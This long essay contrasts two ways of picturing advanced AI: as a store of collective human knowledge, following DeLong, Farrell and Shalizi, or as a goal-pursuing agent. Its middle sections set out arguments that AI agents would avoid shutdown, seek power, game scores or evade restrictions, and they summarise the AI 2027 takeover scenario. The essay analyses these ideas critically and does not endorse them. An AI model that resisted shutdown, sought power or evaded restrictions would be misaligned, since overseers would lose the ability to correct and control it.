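# Is advanced AI a collective store of human knowledge or an autonomous superintelligent agent?

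## Two ways to picture advanced AI

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. The debate about it is older than today's AI, but large language models (LLMs) have changed it. An LLM is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the Agent framing, advanced AI is a system that pursues goals of its own, possibly better than any human could. The best-known arguments that AI could be catastrophic start from this view. In the rival Anthology framing, the real superintelligence is humanity's accumulated, shared knowledge, which already exists and which AI models make accessible. The name echoes "anthology intelligence", a phrase from the economic historian Brad DeLong that Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take up in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay from the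 Knight First Amendment Institute.

A user might give a chatbot her CV and a job advertisement and ask for a cover letter, then ask it to find similar jobs and apply for them.

On the Anthology framing, the letter reads well because many people wrote cover letters before her. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that, through the chatbot, the user is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers whom AI companies pay to rate a model's answers.

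Evidence from a real labour market fits this. In April 2023, the platform Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that drafts a cover letter from the job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications from the months around the launch. Using the tool brought a letter's wording closer to that of the post by 1.31 standard deviations, and the workers who had tailored their letters least before gained the most. The tool thus spread a skill that only some applicants had. Employers adjusted at once, and the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52 percent. This evidence comes from a tool that only wrote letters, however.

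Pulse Nigeria's *ChatGPT can apply for jobs on LinkedIn for you* (2025) describes how ChatGPT handles the second half of the request, submitting job applications. The user uploads a CV, switches on agent mode and asks for applications to a set number of suitable openings. ChatGPT then opens a virtual desktop, searches, fills in the details and pauses for her approval before each submission. Such tasks were short in 2025. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that reviewers found automated tasks in OpenAI's browser tended to stop after a few minutes, while OpenAI says a successor can work on a project for hours. On the Agent framing, what matters is that there is a target (submitted applications), that there are obstacles, and that the system selects actions that get round them.

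Either framing can be made to cover the whole request. A defender of the Anthology framing will point out that people have also written down, many times, how to fill in a job application. A defender of the Agent framing will call the letter a means to an interview. To see where the two framings differ, readers need to know a little about how the system works.

### From text to answers

Developers build an LLM in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of human-made text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, follow the fragment "Elephants don't play" through the process. A new network has random parameters and might put "purple" at the top of its list. The real text continues with "chess". An algorithm measures the error, works backwards through the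 network, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made "chess" more probable. Then it does the same with the next fragment. Formally, training looks for the parameters Θ that maximise

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

which is the log-probability of each token uᵢ given the k tokens before it, summed over the text. The formula contains no term for truth, or for any state of the world outside the text. It rewards fidelity to the record. The record is enormous: GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, the equivalent of some two million books, and newer models train on trillions.

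A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always mean answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from a second network trained to imitate human raters' comparisons of answers. In mathematics and programming, a checker can score the answers instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model produces several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that did better than the rest.

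This last method is important to the dispute because its checker rewards a correct line of reasoning whether or not anyone has ever written it down. People still choose the problems and build the checker, but in the earlier methods they supplied everything, first as writers and then as raters.

### From answers to actions

On its own, the model only turns text into more text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone feeds it back in, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. To build a system that applies for jobs, engineers wrap the model in a program called a harness. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness puts the task and the notes so far into a prompt and passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser. It then adds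 the result to the notes and calls the model again. This loop of reasoning, acting and observing runs until the task is done, without needing a human to steer it.

Errors compound in a loop because each step builds on the one before, whereas a user in a conversation can ignore a bad sentence. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish fifty dependent steps without an error only about 36 percent of the time.

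Is the wrapped system an agent? The word has a loose commercial use, and something tighter is needed here: an agent is a system whose behaviour is well predicted by supposing that it chooses actions to reach a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways, as a device (a rule from inputs to outputs) and as an agent (a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action towards it). Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, pooled, give to what the system actually did, and A the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule yields

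P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

If the agent descriptions made the observed behaviour nine times as probable, the answer is 0.9. A test of this method used a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and coloured balloons. Rules such as "turn when you face a wall" explained some of its paths better, and goals such as "get to the red balloon" explained others better.

Their informal examples include a falling stone, whose path Newton's laws already predict, so supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't improve the prediction. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short to describe. The network that picked moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can be described as a device, with a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, or as an agent that wants to win at Go.

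Other definitions are stricter. *Discovering Agents* (2022) requires that the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if the "submit" button on a job site began to delete applications, a system that would eventually stop pressing it meets this requirement. Barandiaran and Almendros give a much stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself, generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interactions with its environment. They find that LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and they call the LLM a "library-that-talks".

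The job-hunting system can therefore be an agent by the predictive definition but not by theirs, even if everyone agrees on the facts. The Agent framing, with its "goals of its own", falls somewhere between the two definitions. The user supplied the goal of getting applications sent, but a system can end up with a goal nobody intended even if it doesn't generate its goals from nothing. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning arguably makes language models more coherently goal-directed, but that a system trained on a reward may not take that reward as its goal.

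### Three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the wording of the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.

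The Agent framing usually refers to speed or quality superintelligence, and the Anthology framing to the collective form. The collective form is an imperfect fit because the definition requires a system to outstrip any "current" cognitive system. If humanity as a whole counts as a cognitive system, then humanity today cannot meet that requirement. People who say that superintelligence is already here are using a different comparison, most naturally with a single human.

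The forms are also not mutually exclusive. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* describe Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The forms differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks (a collective does best where the work splits into parts). But each could eventually build the others, so in the long run they have the same indirect reach. Someone can therefore accept everything the Anthology framing claims about humanity and still expect humanity to build a different kind of machine.

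### Three questions in one phrase

Much of the argument is about whether AI is "better understood as" a library or an agent. That phrase conflates three questions that have separate answers.

The two pictures differ on where the system's abilities come from, which is a matter of degree. A model fresh from pretraining gets its abilities almost entirely from human writing. Human feedback then adds human judgement, and training in which the model's answers are checked adds things it found by trial and error. Van Duijn and colleagues expect the share found by trial and error to grow, because developers have already used nearly the whole internet and agents generate new data by acting.

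Another question is how the system behaves, which we find out by watching it. A system that began as a store of human knowledge can behave as an agent. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's move-picking network to imitate the recorded games of strong human players, so it began as a store of human moves, but the best short prediction of its play is that it tries to win. Something similar can happen with prose. Andreas (2022) observes in *Language Models as Agent Models* that people write documents to achieve things. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what the writer wanted, and that inference then shapes the text it produces. For example, every genuine cover letter in a training corpus was somebody's attempt to get a job. A sufficiently good record of such attempts is also a record of how to pursue that aim, which a harness can put to use.

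This exposes a gap in arguments on both sides. Farrell and Shalizi argue that anyone who sees budding "self-motivated agents" in today's models has mistaken what kind of thing they are. They may well be right about "self-motivated", since the motive in the job hunt is the user's. But much of their case is about LLMs being made from statistical summaries of text, and a conclusion about behaviour also requires the premise that nothing made this way can pursue a goal. The opposite mistake is to conclude, after watching a system work through a task for hours, that it owes little to the people whose writing it trained on.

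The two descriptions can also be compared by how well they guide prediction and policy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property, and that calling a system goal-directed only reports how well a certain kind of model fits it. If so, no experiment will show that an AI "really" has goals, but one description can still predict better than another, and the ratio A / (A + D) measures only that. The better description may also depend on the decision. A court deciding whether authors deserve payment needs to know where an AI's knowledge came from, while an employer deciding whether to leave a system logged in to the company's accounts overnight needs to know how it behaves.

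### What each framing predicts

The two framings are useful as guides only if they lead to different expectations. The Anthology column below draws largely on Farrell and colleagues, who regard a large model as a lossy summary of its training text. Like a price or a census category, it is a simplified representation from which nobody can recover the full original. The Agent column is based on the assumption that advanced AI pursues goals. Both columns state their positions more sharply than most defenders would like.

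| | Anthology framing | Agent framing |
|---|---|---|
| **New discoveries** | Mostly new combinations of recorded knowledge; weak where the record is thin | Results well beyond the record, above all where a checker can score attempts |
| **Goal pursuit** | Goals come from users, and pursuit fades without human prompting | Pursuit persists through obstacles, sometimes against instructions |
| **Failures** | Invented facts, sameness, poor results in rare or novel cases | Competent action towards the wrong end, such as gaming a score or evading a restriction |
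| **Division of gains** | A contest between the people who produce knowledge and the owners of the models | Gains go to whoever controls the system, and human bargaining power shrinks |

The row on discoveries is hard to score because Farrell and colleagues allow that models may find patterns in human knowledge that no individual human could see. A surprising result would therefore count against their view only if recombining existing knowledge could not plausibly explain it.

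The cover letters also complicate the row on gains, because wider access to a skill need not spread the rewards more widely. Once employers on Freelancer.com could no longer tell applicants apart by their letters, they relied on track records instead. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's reputation score rose by 22 percent, which Cui and colleagues think may favour established workers over newcomers. Employers can also have AI read the letters. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that when various models wrote letters from a CV and a job description, AI evaluators preferred those by certain models, whatever the quality of the candidate.

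## Superintelligence as an agent with goals

The Agent framing is about half a century older than large language models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

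That proviso concerns the machine's goals. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. The explosion itself requires only that machines be skilled at design and that each improvement not make the next one much harder to find. The second assumption may be false, in which case progress could slow down instead.

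The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as the "singularity" in his essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He expected a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, because a greater intelligence would solve problems much faster than people do. People are already faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, while natural selection has to test each solution in the world. Besides a lone machine, Vinge considered better human brains, people joined so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, and large networks that "wake up" together with their users. A founding text of the Agent framing thus left room for a collective superintelligence, although the idea that spread was of a machine that improves itself.

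### A score for intelligence

Good and Vinge compared machine intelligence with human intelligence but offered no way to measure either. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, supplies a measure. An agent's intelligence, on their definition, is its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

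π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, that returns an observation and a reward after every action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's score.

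The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a test question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but testers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a measure based on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

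Legg and Hutter also consider a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. They ask whether a library or the internet would then be intelligent, and answer that knowledge isn't enough because a system must also be able to use it for some purpose. This rules out a shelf of books, but not everything the Anthology framing covers, because their formula puts no limit on what happens inside the agent π. Humanity together with its libraries could in principle get a score, and presumably a high one.

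### Any goal, but similar means

The formula works for any goal, because the environment decides what earns a reward. Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about real machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument for it is that predicting what actions will lead to takes the same skill whatever the goal. For example, a chess program that can find the best move can also find the worst one if a programmer reverses the sign of its evaluation. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal, but it gives no reason to expect that developers will build a machine with a bizarre one.

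Bostrom added the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because those are useful for almost anything. One is self-preservation, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Others usually listed are gaining resources and information, and protecting one's own goals, since a machine that stops wanting to make paperclips will make fewer of them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, disputes the last of these, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

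A small example illustrates the reasoning behind the convergence thesis. An agent must choose between move A, which leads to one end state, and move B, which lets it then choose among three others. Because the agent's values are unknown, each end state is assigned a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to be the best one. Three of them are reachable through B, so B is the right first move with probability 3/4. With n end states reachable through B, the probability is n/(n + 1), or about 99.9 percent when n is 1,000. If A means shutting down and B means staying on, an agent with a random goal will usually have a reason to stay on, even though survival is not one of its goals.

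The result depends on how the values are set. If a designer gives the end state behind A the highest value, A is always best, however many end states lie behind B. If the three end states behind B are nearly identical and the agent values them equally, there are only two values to compare, and the probability that B is best falls to 1/2.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which have a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, a reward for each state, and a discount rate that sets how much later rewards count. They define a state's power, roughly, as the best score an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If every reward is a random number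 between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The proof assumes that the options on the right include a copy of every option on the left and at least one more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right the better choice. This pairs each rearrangement of a reward function that makes left better with a different one that makes right better, so left cannot be the better choice under more than half of the rearrangements.

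If the environment has this symmetry, keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate. A looser symmetry is enough for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, and Turner and colleagues show that such an agent tends to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, running into a ghost leaves only the game-over screen, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

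Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theorems cover perfect agents in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. The theorems give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards. They also don't establish when power in this sense comes at the expense of others, so the claim that such agents would gather resources to everyone else's detriment is a conjecture. According to a footnote reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the work also assumes that the reward function describes what the trained agent is trying to achieve, which is sometimes untrue.

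On his website, TurnTrout, Alexander Turner now calls perfect agents a misleading way to think about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. His later results apply to decision procedures he calls retargetable, meaning that changing their settings points them at different outcomes. When most of the available outcomes require staying switched on, most settings will lead to one of those outcomes, even if the procedure is far from perfect. Turner says the systems covered include agents that accept any good-enough plan and some systems trained by reinforcement learning. This makes the results more relevant to real AI, but they are still based on counting settings and don't show which ones training is likely to produce.

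### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would pursue it, or that those that did would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

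Thorstad also argues that the counting argument undermines itself. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, each something like counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the set. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' reasoning implies that most agents will enter it, so the danger has an easy fix. Alternatively, a capable agent will notice that the sheep-counting states are all alike and value them alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

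The second answer is surely right. It is the near-copies case from the example above, and it shows that counting states proves little about shutdown. It weakens the informal argument less, because the futures open to a machine that stays on differ in ways that matter for many goals.

The remaining disagreement is about how much anyone knows about an AI's goals. The theorems assume ignorance of those goals. Thorstad replies that developers aren't ignorant, since a system that has learned from nearly all areas of human writing has also learned a good deal of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model has moral knowledge, which few people doubt, but experiments on model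 behaviour are a better test than interviews of whether such knowledge governs what a system does when it has a task and tools.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position. He proves that, on several natural definitions, power is useful to agents with random goals, but that no such definition can rank every pair of options. His proof uses a case with four possible outcomes. Under Veto, the agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. Under Boost, it raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with anything except one outcome is certain to be satisfied under Veto, but has a 5/6 chance under Boost. An agent that cares about only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it under Veto and a 1/2 chance under Boost. Which option gives more power depends on the goal,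 so an observer who doesn't know the goal can't predict which option the agent will choose.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than that, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts a lot if some AI will have a good chance of such power, but may predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and seeking it is risky. The convergence argument therefore depends on Good's intelligence explosion, or on something else that puts one system far ahead of everyone.

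### Why a text predictor might pursue goals

These arguments are about agents, but pretraining produces only a text predictor. Predicting text doesn't require goals, and Tarsney agrees that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own. He still expects developers to build agents around them, because a system that carries out plans can do paid work.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals, because it strengthens whatever led to success. In most successful attempts at a long task with obstacles, the model will have kept to the target, detected failures and tried other routes. Training on tasks therefore selects for goal pursuit, even if nobody writes a goal into the model. This is a claim about behaviour and doesn't require the model to want anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a consistent result: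 language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. The paper also warns that punishing such actions may not remove them. Because they often lead to useful results, training could end up rewarding the ones that are harder to detect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this kind of selection. They argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until performance improves, but they don't know what aims the AI has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced, among other things, a taste for sugar. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain no energy. A machine trained to be useful could likewise end up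 with aims that have little to do with usefulness and that it could satisfy best in a world without people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt, which a bill now before the US Congress would begin in the United States.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of this argument in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. As he describes it, a model that learns from thousands of different tasks that gaining power helps may apply that lesson to the real world, which to the model is just another task. He considers this a vague argument about incentives rather than a proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models take on a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from their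 training text. Amodei says later training mostly selects among these characters and does less to create a new goal.

Amodei's own worry is milder and harder to dismiss. He argues that training is unpredictable and that some of the strange behaviours it produces will be coherent, persistent and destructive. For example, the many stories in the training text in which AI rebels against humanity could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour. If he is right, human writing supplies some of an AI's motives as well as its knowledge, so training on a store of it can produce a dangerous agent. He considers misalignment a real risk but far from inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that training will almost always produce goals that developers didn't intend. The comparison with evolution can't establish that, because developers, unlike evolution, can test and correct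 their systems along the way.

### The danger and the promise

If advanced AI is an agent that outclasses people, the central danger is that people lose control of it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, compares building such agents to playing with fire and divides the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) agents that share human aims are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some agents that don't share human aims seek power over people; (5) together they disempower humanity; and (6) this is a catastrophe. The conclusion requires all six, so if each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 26 percent, which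 is still alarming.

The central promise of these same abilities is very fast progress. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. The picture has spread beyond the AI companies. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites it and defines superintelligence as AI agents that generally outperform humans. However, this country would also be a collective, and much of its strength would come from numbers and the division of labour.

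*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes both the danger and the promise of superintelligent AI. A fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, each generation helps to build the next, and by late 2027 hundreds of thousands of copies are doing research far faster than any human team. The company then finds evidence that its best system is working against it. In one ending, the company continues anyway, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. The forecast depends on the assumption that AI research will speed itself up this much. Amodei reports that this feedback loop has already started at Anthropic, where AI writes much of the code.

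Loss of control is only one of the five dangers that Amodei draws from his image. The others are that terrorists or other individuals use AI to cause destruction, that a dictator or a company uses it to seize power, that it puts people out of work or concentrates wealth, and that the world changes too fast. All four could happen even if AI does exactly what its users ask. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats loss of control as a special case of a wider problem, the discovery of technologies that are easy to make and hard to defend against. An obedient superintelligence would find both cures and such technologies faster, but the defences would often depend on laws and institutions that change at their usual pace.

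## Brad DeLong's claim that humanity is already the superintelligence

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, thinks people built a superintelligence long ago, out of themselves, whereas Good, Vinge and Bostrom wrote about one that people might build in the future. He calls it the Anthology Super-Intelligence, or ASI, which is also the usual abbreviation for artificial superintelligence. *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, his lecture outline of June 2025, defines an anthology intelligence as one that is collective, cumulative and self-reinforcing, as opposed to a number of individual brains. DeLong worked out its prehistory in a lecture at Oxford in April 2026 and returned to the first step of the argument in May.

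### From weak individuals to a strong band

DeLong (2026) begins his argument in *Anthology Super-Intelligence* with the claim that people do badly on their own. His example is *Naked and Afraid*, a television show that drops two people into a wilderness without clothes and with one tool each. Melissa Miller, an expert in wilderness survival, took a fishing line to the Ecuadorian Amazon, and her partner Chance Davis, a former US Army Ranger, took a knife. In 21 days she lost 17 pounds and he lost 32. DeLong estimates that Miller would have lost only about nine pounds if she had stayed still and fasted, so her efforts to find food and stay safe used more energy than they brought in. The show removes companions, tools and familiar surroundings together, so the example can't separate their effects. But the contestants' large brains and relevant training weren't enough to feed them.

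In the Oxford lecture *Theories of Economic History III*, DeLong (2026) finds an early case of a group dividing up mental labour at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site by the upper Jordan where human ancestors camped about 700,000 years ago. There were perhaps a hundred of them, with brains about two-thirds the size of ours and nothing we would call language. They dragged blocks of basalt from miles away, made stone tools in one area and kept a fire going in another, and ate many species of fish and plants, including a prickly water lily that grows underwater. DeLong argues that no one member could have known everything the camp knew, so different members must have known different things.

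DeLong is confident that by 70,000 years ago gossip had made a band of about fifty people an anthology intelligence, because whatever one of them knew, the others soon knew too. He infers this from how people behave today. They can hardly stop themselves from passing on what they hear, and he reasons that such a strong habit must have brought a great advantage. DeLong himself warns that work on this subject tends to degenerate into just-so stories that support somebody's position in a current debate.

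Knowledge passed on by gossip is soon forgotten. Less was lost between generations once people settled down to farm, because they could own more tools than they could carry and build reminders of what they knew into their surroundings. Writing, from about 3000 BC, let people learn from strangers and the dead. DeLong thinks it made little difference for its first few thousand years, and it preserved useful lies along with the knowledge. Science came much later and gave people a reason to keep ideas because they were true rather than because they pleased the group or its rulers.

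In *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, DeLong (2025) lists most of these steps. He first drew up the list about three years earlier, in reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, who had named three "magics", or ways of learning about the world: recorded history, science and AI. DeLong counts five before AI: tools, language, writing, exchange (which grew into markets and lets specialists work together) and science. He leaves open whether AI is a sixth.

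In the May follow-up, DeLong makes his most ambitious claim, that humans are a cooperative organism whose intelligence emerged from its cooperation, rather than clever animals who learned to cooperate. His own figures don't fit this order very well. Brains have grown by about half since the camp on the Jordan, and they now burn some 500 of the 2,500 calories a person uses in a day, which he takes as a sign that a big brain is worth the energy it uses. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, on whom DeLong relies, instead describes a loop in which shared skills changed which bodies and brains did well, and people with those bodies and brains could then learn more from others.

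### How fast did the collective learn?

The Oxford lecture also attaches a number to the story. DeLong wants the growth rate of "technology", by which he means people's collective ability to manipulate nature and organise themselves. He has no direct measure of it, so he derives it from two things that historians can at least guess at:

growth of technology = growth of income per head + ½ × growth of population

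Population is in the formula because land is limited. If a population doubles on the same land and everyone stays as rich as before, better technique must have made up for the smaller share of land per person. The ½ sets how much land matters compared with ideas. A weight of 0 would mean land doesn't matter, and a weight of 1 would mean extra workers produce nothing. DeLong picks the middle and says he would gladly adopt a better alternative.

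For the year −70,000 he starts with 5,000 people living on the equivalent of $1,600 a year. For −3,000 he has 45 million people living on $1,200. The rate is then

[½ × ln(45,000,000 / 5,000) + ln(1,200 / 1,600)] / 67,000

The first term is 4.55 and the second is −0.29. Their sum, 4.26, divided by 67,000 years is 0.000064, or 0.0064 percent a year (DeLong gives 0.007). At that rate, technology improved by about 0.6 percent a century and ended up 71 times better than it began.

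Income falls in this calculation because farmers ate worse than foragers and were shorter and sicker. Farming made it easier to raise children, so the population grew until land became scarce. Humanity as a whole became far more capable while the typical person became poorer, so growth in shared knowledge does not necessarily benefit everybody.

The figure of 5,000 is the weak point because it counts only the bands, perhaps a hundred of them, from which people today appear to get nearly all their ancestry. In the same lecture, the estimate for all *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 people, or about 400,000 including the Neanderthals, Denisovans and others who also left genes in people alive now. DeLong (2026) starts from 10,000 foragers in *WEEK 2*, a page for his graduate course. The table repeats the calculation with each figure, leaving everything else unchanged.

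| People in −70,000 | Improvement in technology by −3,000 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 71-fold | 0.0064% |
| 10,000 | 50-fold | 0.0058% |
| 200,000 | 11-fold | 0.0036% |
| 400,000 | 8-fold | 0.0031% |

The choice of starting population can halve the growth rate and cut the total improvement by a factor of nine. The final population matters less. If only 22.5 million people were alive in 3000 BC, DeLong's rate falls from 0.0064 to 0.0058 percent. Starting with 5,000 people also counts the replacement of other human groups as technical progress. That is reasonable if the 5,000 spread because they had better language, but DeLong admits that they may have spread by luck. The formula also assumes a fixed supply of land, although people spread over most of the world in this period. DeLong replies in part that learning to live in a new environment is itself knowledge.

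However, every row of the table gives less than 1 percent a century, which is the result DeLong's argument needs. He remarks that a general intelligence is supposed to be able to improve itself, and that people were not very good at it then. They later got better at it. *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor* (DeLong, 2026) puts growth at under 3 percent a century before the year 200, 8 percent a century from 800 to 1600, and 2 percent a year today. At the prehistoric rate of 0.0064 percent a year, one year of today's progress would have taken about 310 years.

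This looks rather like a slow version of Good's intelligence explosion, with larger populations and better ways of sharing and testing ideas in place of better machine designs. The calculation doesn't show what caused the acceleration, and it measures output, which is very different from intelligence. But if DeLong is right about the causes, we could expect a new technology for sharing knowledge to speed up progress again.

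### Intelligence and intellect

Most of DeLong's history is about people. To explain how LLMs fit in, he turns to Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article on large models as cultural technologies. In his March talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun's 1959 book *The House of Intellect*. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with that person. Intellect is intelligence that people have stored as signs, habits and chains of reasoning, so that others can use the results without repeating the work. His example is the alphabet. Inventing it took great intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, an intelligent man, never did.

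Shalizi's argument has five steps:

1. Generative AI retrieves and combines information.
2. It does so by means of formulas it has learned, such as templates, genres and stereotypes.
3. Much of human culture also consists of formulas.
4. Formulas are traditions.
5. Generative AI is therefore mechanised tradition.

The second step is easiest to see when a model makes a mistake. Shalizi comments that one output was all wrong about him and completely right about a lot of people like him. The model had the formula for describing such a person but lacked the facts about Shalizi himself.

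He doesn't mean "formulaic" as an insult. Singers of oral epics relied on stock phrases, folktales share their plots, and following a tradition saves everyone from thinking each problem through. In an earlier essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) points out that scientific papers in any one field follow nearly the same outline, so a reader can quickly find which chemicals the experimenters used.

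People absorb a tradition by spending years among its products and practising, ideally under someone who already knows it. A model picks up only the outward forms. Shalizi thinks this may sometimes be enough, because some traditions may consist of little else, but that it may also produce a shambles. A model also misses whatever isn't online, including unwritten languages, secretive crafts and anything really new. Shalizi sees an "all-access pass to the House of Intellect" rather than Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter.

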